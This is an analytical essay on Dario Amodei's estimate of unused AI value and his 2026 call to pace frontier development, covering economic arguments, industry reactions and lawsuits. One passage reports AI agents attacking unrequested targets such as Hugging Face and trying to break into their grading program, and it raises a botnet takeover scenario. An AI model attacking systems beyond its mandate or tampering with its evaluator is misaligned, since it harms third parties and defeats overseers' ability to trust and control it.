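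Amodei's commercial interest doesn't make his estimate false, but it is a reason to check the estimate independently. He also has information that outsiders lack, because Anthropic can see how companies use Claude and where they get stuck. And the estimate partly goes against his interest. If customers get a tenth or less of the possible value from these systems nearly four years after ChatGPT made them popular, the industry has done a poor job of making them useful.

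The commercial interest matters more for estimates of potential value than of realised value. Realised value can be checked against evidence from people who have no AI to sell, such as the Census Bureau and academic economists who survey workers, and both find that use is still limited. Potential value is harder to check independently. The most detailed estimates come from Anthropic, which used Claude to judge how much time Claude saves.

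## Whether the claim fits with the call to slow AI development

Amodei gave his estimate three days after publishing an essay that urged AI companies to slow down. Whether the two conflict depends on what he wants to slow. They can seem to conflict because someone who thinks the world gets a tenth or less of AI's potential value might be expected to want more AI sooner.

### What Amodei wants to slow

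In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on companies to slow frontier development, the building of AI models more capable than any that exist. He didn't ask anyone to stop training models, and he expected progress to still seem fast. He proposed that companies take enough time to align each model (make it behave as its developers intend) and build safeguards, and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so.

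In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones held back. By September, two developments had persuaded him to call for one. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to break into the program that graded their performance. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds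 of billions of dollars of damage.

He gave a similar reason in a television interview at about the same time. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he called AI's exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down". In both the essay and the interview, his reason is how fast AI is advancing, which doesn't depend on how much of it people use.

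Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believed if developers had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

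The essay's plan has three steps. At Dreamforce, Amodei went through much the same plan using his analogy of a car company whose competitor has had a brake failure:

| Who acts | In the essay | At Dreamforce | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees | Examines its own record, becomes more transparent, invests more in safety | Only the company's decision |
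| Companies in democratic countries | Agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress | Agree on standards for the industry | Government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult |
| Governments | Democratic countries try to coordinate with authoritarian ones | Add an international component | Ways to check that countries comply |

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Their presence on site would make a slowdown easier to verify, but it doesn't determine how fast AI is developed. The limits on progress come in the second step, which no company can take alone.

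Amodei had support inside the industry. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an earlier open letter calling for the ability to pace frontier development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

### Slower development and wider use

Frontier development and diffusion are different activities, so someone can consistently want slower development and faster diffusion. Anthropic, for example, could test its next model for six extra months and use that time to help customers connect the current model to their records. Amodei's remark already separates the two, because he imagines development stopping and claims that most of the benefit would still be to come.

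A data centre can train new models or run existing ones, so a company that trains less has more computing power for its customers. But if customers use existing models more, the company earns more and can spend the extra income on building the next model faster. Wider use of existing models could therefore make a slowdown harder to maintain.

Whether the claim fits with the call to slow development also depends on which danger a person has in mind. Amodei listed loss of control over AI, its misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Slower frontier development is most directly relevant to loss of control, which becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. Economic disruption depends much more on diffusion. A model that could do half the work of a call centre displaces nobody until the call centre starts using it. If 90 percent of existing models' value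 is still unused, much of the disruption they could cause is probably still to come, and a pause in development wouldn't prevent it. Someone worried mainly about jobs would have reason to slow diffusion, which Amodei wants to speed up.

### The argument from unused value

Amodei may not have intended it, but his estimate can be used to argue that people would lose less from a slowdown than it seems. If he is right, most of the value of existing models is unused, and people could obtain it without stronger models.

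Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese account of the conference, states this argument most clearly. It treats the low percentage as the main support for Amodei's position, arguing that companies could keep benefiting from AI for a long time even if the models stopped improving. The summary above the article attributes this reasoning to Amodei, but in the article itself it reads as the writer's interpretation of what he said.

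Other reports suggest that Amodei made the remark when asked what had surprised him, but in Huxiu's account Benioff had asked what the business managers watching should do now. Amodei then described how Paul, Anthropic's chief business officer, follows the company's sales. The records are still in Salesforce, but Paul no longer goes through dashboards. He asks Claude for the week's ten largest deals and the ten most likely to fall through, then asks what the stalled deals have in common and how to rescue them. Amodei's point was that AI can already do this, but few organisations have built it into their work.

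In that setting, the percentage is more advice and a sales pitch to customers than a defence of slowing down. Salesforce has published the full keynote on YouTube, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, so the order of the questions is easy to check. For now, the inference is best credited to Huxiu. It isn't a strained reading, because Amodei supplied its first premise in the same conversation in which he explained his plan.

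Amodei did argue in the essay that a slowdown could require little sacrifice, but for a different reason. If the leading developers slowed down together, none of them would have to give up its commercial advantage, and the United States could keep its lead. But a slowdown that left the relative positions of companies and countries unchanged could still deprive users of some benefits.

The argument from unused value is incomplete, because a new model can still be valuable when much of the value of existing models is unused. The loss from a slowdown is the difference between the benefit people would get at full speed and at the slower speed. Showing that this loss is small requires assuming that people will take up existing models about as quickly when no better ones are coming.

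### An example of growth

Suppose that AI could bring benefits worth 100 a year and that people now get 8. The benefit they get doubles every year, whatever happens to the models. The realised share then depends on how fast the potential grows:

| Years from now | Benefit people get | Share if potential is frozen | Share if potential grows 50% a year | Share if potential triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
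| 0 | 8 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 16 | 16% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 32 | 32% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 64 | 64% | 19.0% | 2.4% |

After two years, people get 32 in every case, whether that is 32 percent of the potential or 3.6.

In this example users lose nothing from a slowdown for three years, but only because the example assumes that adoption doesn't depend on frontier progress. Suppose instead that freezing the models cut the yearly growth in benefits from 100 to 50 percent. After two years people would get 18 instead of 32. The realised share would still have risen from 8 to 18 percent, while without the freeze it could have fallen to 3.6 percent. A government that judged its policy by the realised share would call the freeze a success, even though people had lost nearly half the benefit they would have had without it.

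The unused value would also run out. If the realised share is 8 percent today and doubles every year, it reaches 100 percent after about 3.6 years. Starting from 5 percent takes 4.3 years, and starting from 10 percent takes 3.3. Even a share of 24 percent, the highest in the earlier calculations for the United States, would leave room for two years of doubling. So if adoption were independent of the frontier, the argument would support the extra year or two that Amodei wrote about, almost regardless of the exact percentage, but it wouldn't support a permanent halt.

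Yearly doubling is a generous assumption, however. The share of American working hours that AI saves grew by only about a third a year between late 2024 and mid-2026. At that rate, going from 8 to 100 would take nearly nine years. The unused value would then last longer, but the models were improving throughout that period, and growth might have been slower if they hadn't.

### What a slowdown could still cost

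Some benefits can't come from existing models. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Suppose a future model would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. If a slowdown delays the treatment by a year, 100,000 people who would have lived will die, and using today's models better for office work would not make up for those deaths.

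Pacing would only postpone such a treatment, and existing models may speed up some medical research in the meantime, but patients would still lose out from the delay. Amodei answers that the delay improves safety. The extra year is worthwhile if it prevents a disaster that would have killed more people or set medicine back further. The harm to patients doesn't refute this argument, which already takes that harm into account, but the argument also has nothing to do with unused value.

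The argument from unused value works best for ordinary office work, where using an old model better can produce the same kind of benefit as a stronger model.

New models also bring in new users. A programmer who found an early chatbot useless may come back for an agent that can finish the job, and a new release gives managers a reason to reconsider a tool they had dismissed. If much of adoption happens this way, the benefits people get will grow more slowly once releases slow down. The American figures aren't enough to estimate how much more slowly, because nobody knows how many hours workers would be saving now with only the models of 2024.

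Frequent releases can delay adoption too. If a bank's lawyers and security staff need nine months to approve a model, and its supplier releases a new one every six, each model is out of date by the time the bank approves it. Some customers will wait for the next version. Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that pacing can increase speed, with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A slowdown at the frontier also needn't stop companies from making existing models cheaper, connecting them to more software or making agents easier to supervise. These improvements all encourage adoption without requiring more capable models than those that already exist.

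How much this objection matters depends on why people aren't using AI already. A slowdown in development would delay few benefits where organisations are slow to adopt models that already do the job well. Slow adoption probably explains a good part of the gap in office work. A slowdown would delay more benefits where the models aren't yet good enough.

A slowdown might also cut the income that pays for AI. Dave Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Ahead of its share sale, the company advertises a total addressable market of $30 trillion, the revenue it would earn if it won every possible customer. Investors attracted by that figure are presumably counting on much better models than today's.

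But existing models earn money too, and developing new ones is expensive. Karpf also mentions that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row, so it could probably keep operating for some time with the models it has. If its customers went from using 8 percent of the potential to 16 percent, and paid the same for each use, its revenue would double without a new model.

Slowing down alone would be much harder, because customers could move to a rival with a better model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) repeats Anthropic's earlier point that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front. Coordination is meant to solve this. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can restrain itself and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. That is a fair point about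 Amodei's incentives, but it doesn't show that the industry couldn't afford a slower pace.

The last drawback is that wider use of existing models carries its own risks. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per day of doing serious damage. With 1,000 agents at work, the world can expect one such accident every 1,000 days, or nearly three years, and with a million agents it can expect one every day. The risk rises even though the agents are no more capable than before, because there are more of them and companies have given them access to more records and accounts.

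A slowdown could also help here by giving developers time to find faults in models they already know. If they made each agent ten times safer, a million agents would cause an accident every ten days instead of every day. That is still a hundred times as many accidents as at the start, so wider use is desirable only where the benefits exceed the harm. Models already in use would still need checks during a slowdown at the frontier.

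Of these four drawbacks, the loss of benefits that only stronger models can bring is the hardest to assess from the percentage alone, and the effect on adoption is the most uncertain. Low use suggests that a short slowdown would sacrifice less in office work, but it doesn't show whether a slowdown is worthwhile overall. That depends mostly on how dangerous the next models would be and how much safer the extra time would make them.

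### Huang's and Altman's positions

Jensen Huang, who spoke later in the same keynote, rejected the idea that the industry should slow down together. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said, as Stanciuc reported. According to Huxiu, he described safety as an engineering problem and said a company that isn't confident in its system should fix it before releasing it. But he saw one company's faulty product as no reason to hold back everyone else, and said the industry as a whole should "run as fast as you can".

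Huang thought there was no need to choose between speed and safety. Huxiu paraphrased him as saying that industries have always moved at full speed while adding safety measures. He expected the market to punish companies that sold defective products, and thought existing commercial and product liability law could handle the remaining problems.

This works best for faults that show up in testing or that harm a paying customer, who can sue or buy elsewhere. It works less well for the kind of accident Amodei fears. The victims of a botnet may have no dealings with the company that built the model, and few companies could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Huang's comparison can also support regulation, because American law has required airbags in new cars since the late 1990s.

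Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train AI models, so Huang has an interest in fast frontier development. But running existing models takes chips too. If people used ten times as much of the potential of today's AI, Nvidia could sell a great many chips even while frontier development slowed.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both backed Amodei's call online, Kelly reported, and Huxiu adds that Altman was willing to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. On stage, however, Altman said he was a little disappointed by the tone of the discussion. He thought it dangerous for companies to suggest that they would slow down or behave responsibly only if their rivals did, because the public would then ask what they would do if a rival behaved badly. He thought each company has to make its systems safe regardless of what the others do.

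Altman called the Hugging Face incident a wake-up call and said the public's fears were entirely reasonable. But he was confident that the future would remain centred on people however capable AI systems became, and LeMagIT counts him, with Huang and Benioff, among those who preferred self-regulation to legal limits.

His criticism is fair about safety testing, since any company can test its own models thoroughly without waiting for the others. Anthropic's commitment on evaluators didn't depend on anyone else either. The criticism is less convincing about speed, because a company that slows down alone bears all the losses from doing so, while a less careful rival may build the dangerous model anyway.

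Benioff wanted the companies to set their own pace and be held accountable for the results. The headline of *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026) summarizes his message as "Regulate yourselves or get sued".

### What has followed

Lawsuits over the slowdown itself began within days. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competition law restricts such agreements because customers have no better alternative when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly.

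The suit targets the second step of Amodei's plan, where he had expected legal trouble. He had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. According to an OpenAI executive cited by Huxiu, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been talking privately for weeks and had begun to discuss a permanent industry safety body.

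Critics of the antitrust exemption doubt that the companies need it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for it a ruse and propose another way to structure the talks. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

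The unused-value argument isn't much of a defence for the companies. If it is right, subscribers would lose little from a slowdown, because most of them could get far more from the models they already pay for. But they are still entitled to competition between the companies, even if they use the models badly.

Anthropic went on releasing stronger models. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, eight weeks after the essay, and scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, up from the previous record of 169, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equaled roughly four months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it by 17 November.

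The release didn't break a promise, because Amodei had said pacing didn't mean halting and Anthropic had committed itself only to evaluators. Much of the work on the model may have been done before September. Still, these scores showed no sign that progress at the frontier had slowed. The stronger models may also have lowered the share of AI's potential value being used that autumn.

Later in November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thought stopping or pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of its benefits.

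Amodei acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading company has more influence over how carefully others behave but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic was racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety, and so was encouraging its rivals to race too. Mowshowitz added that, by Amodei's account, a company can still set an example from second place.
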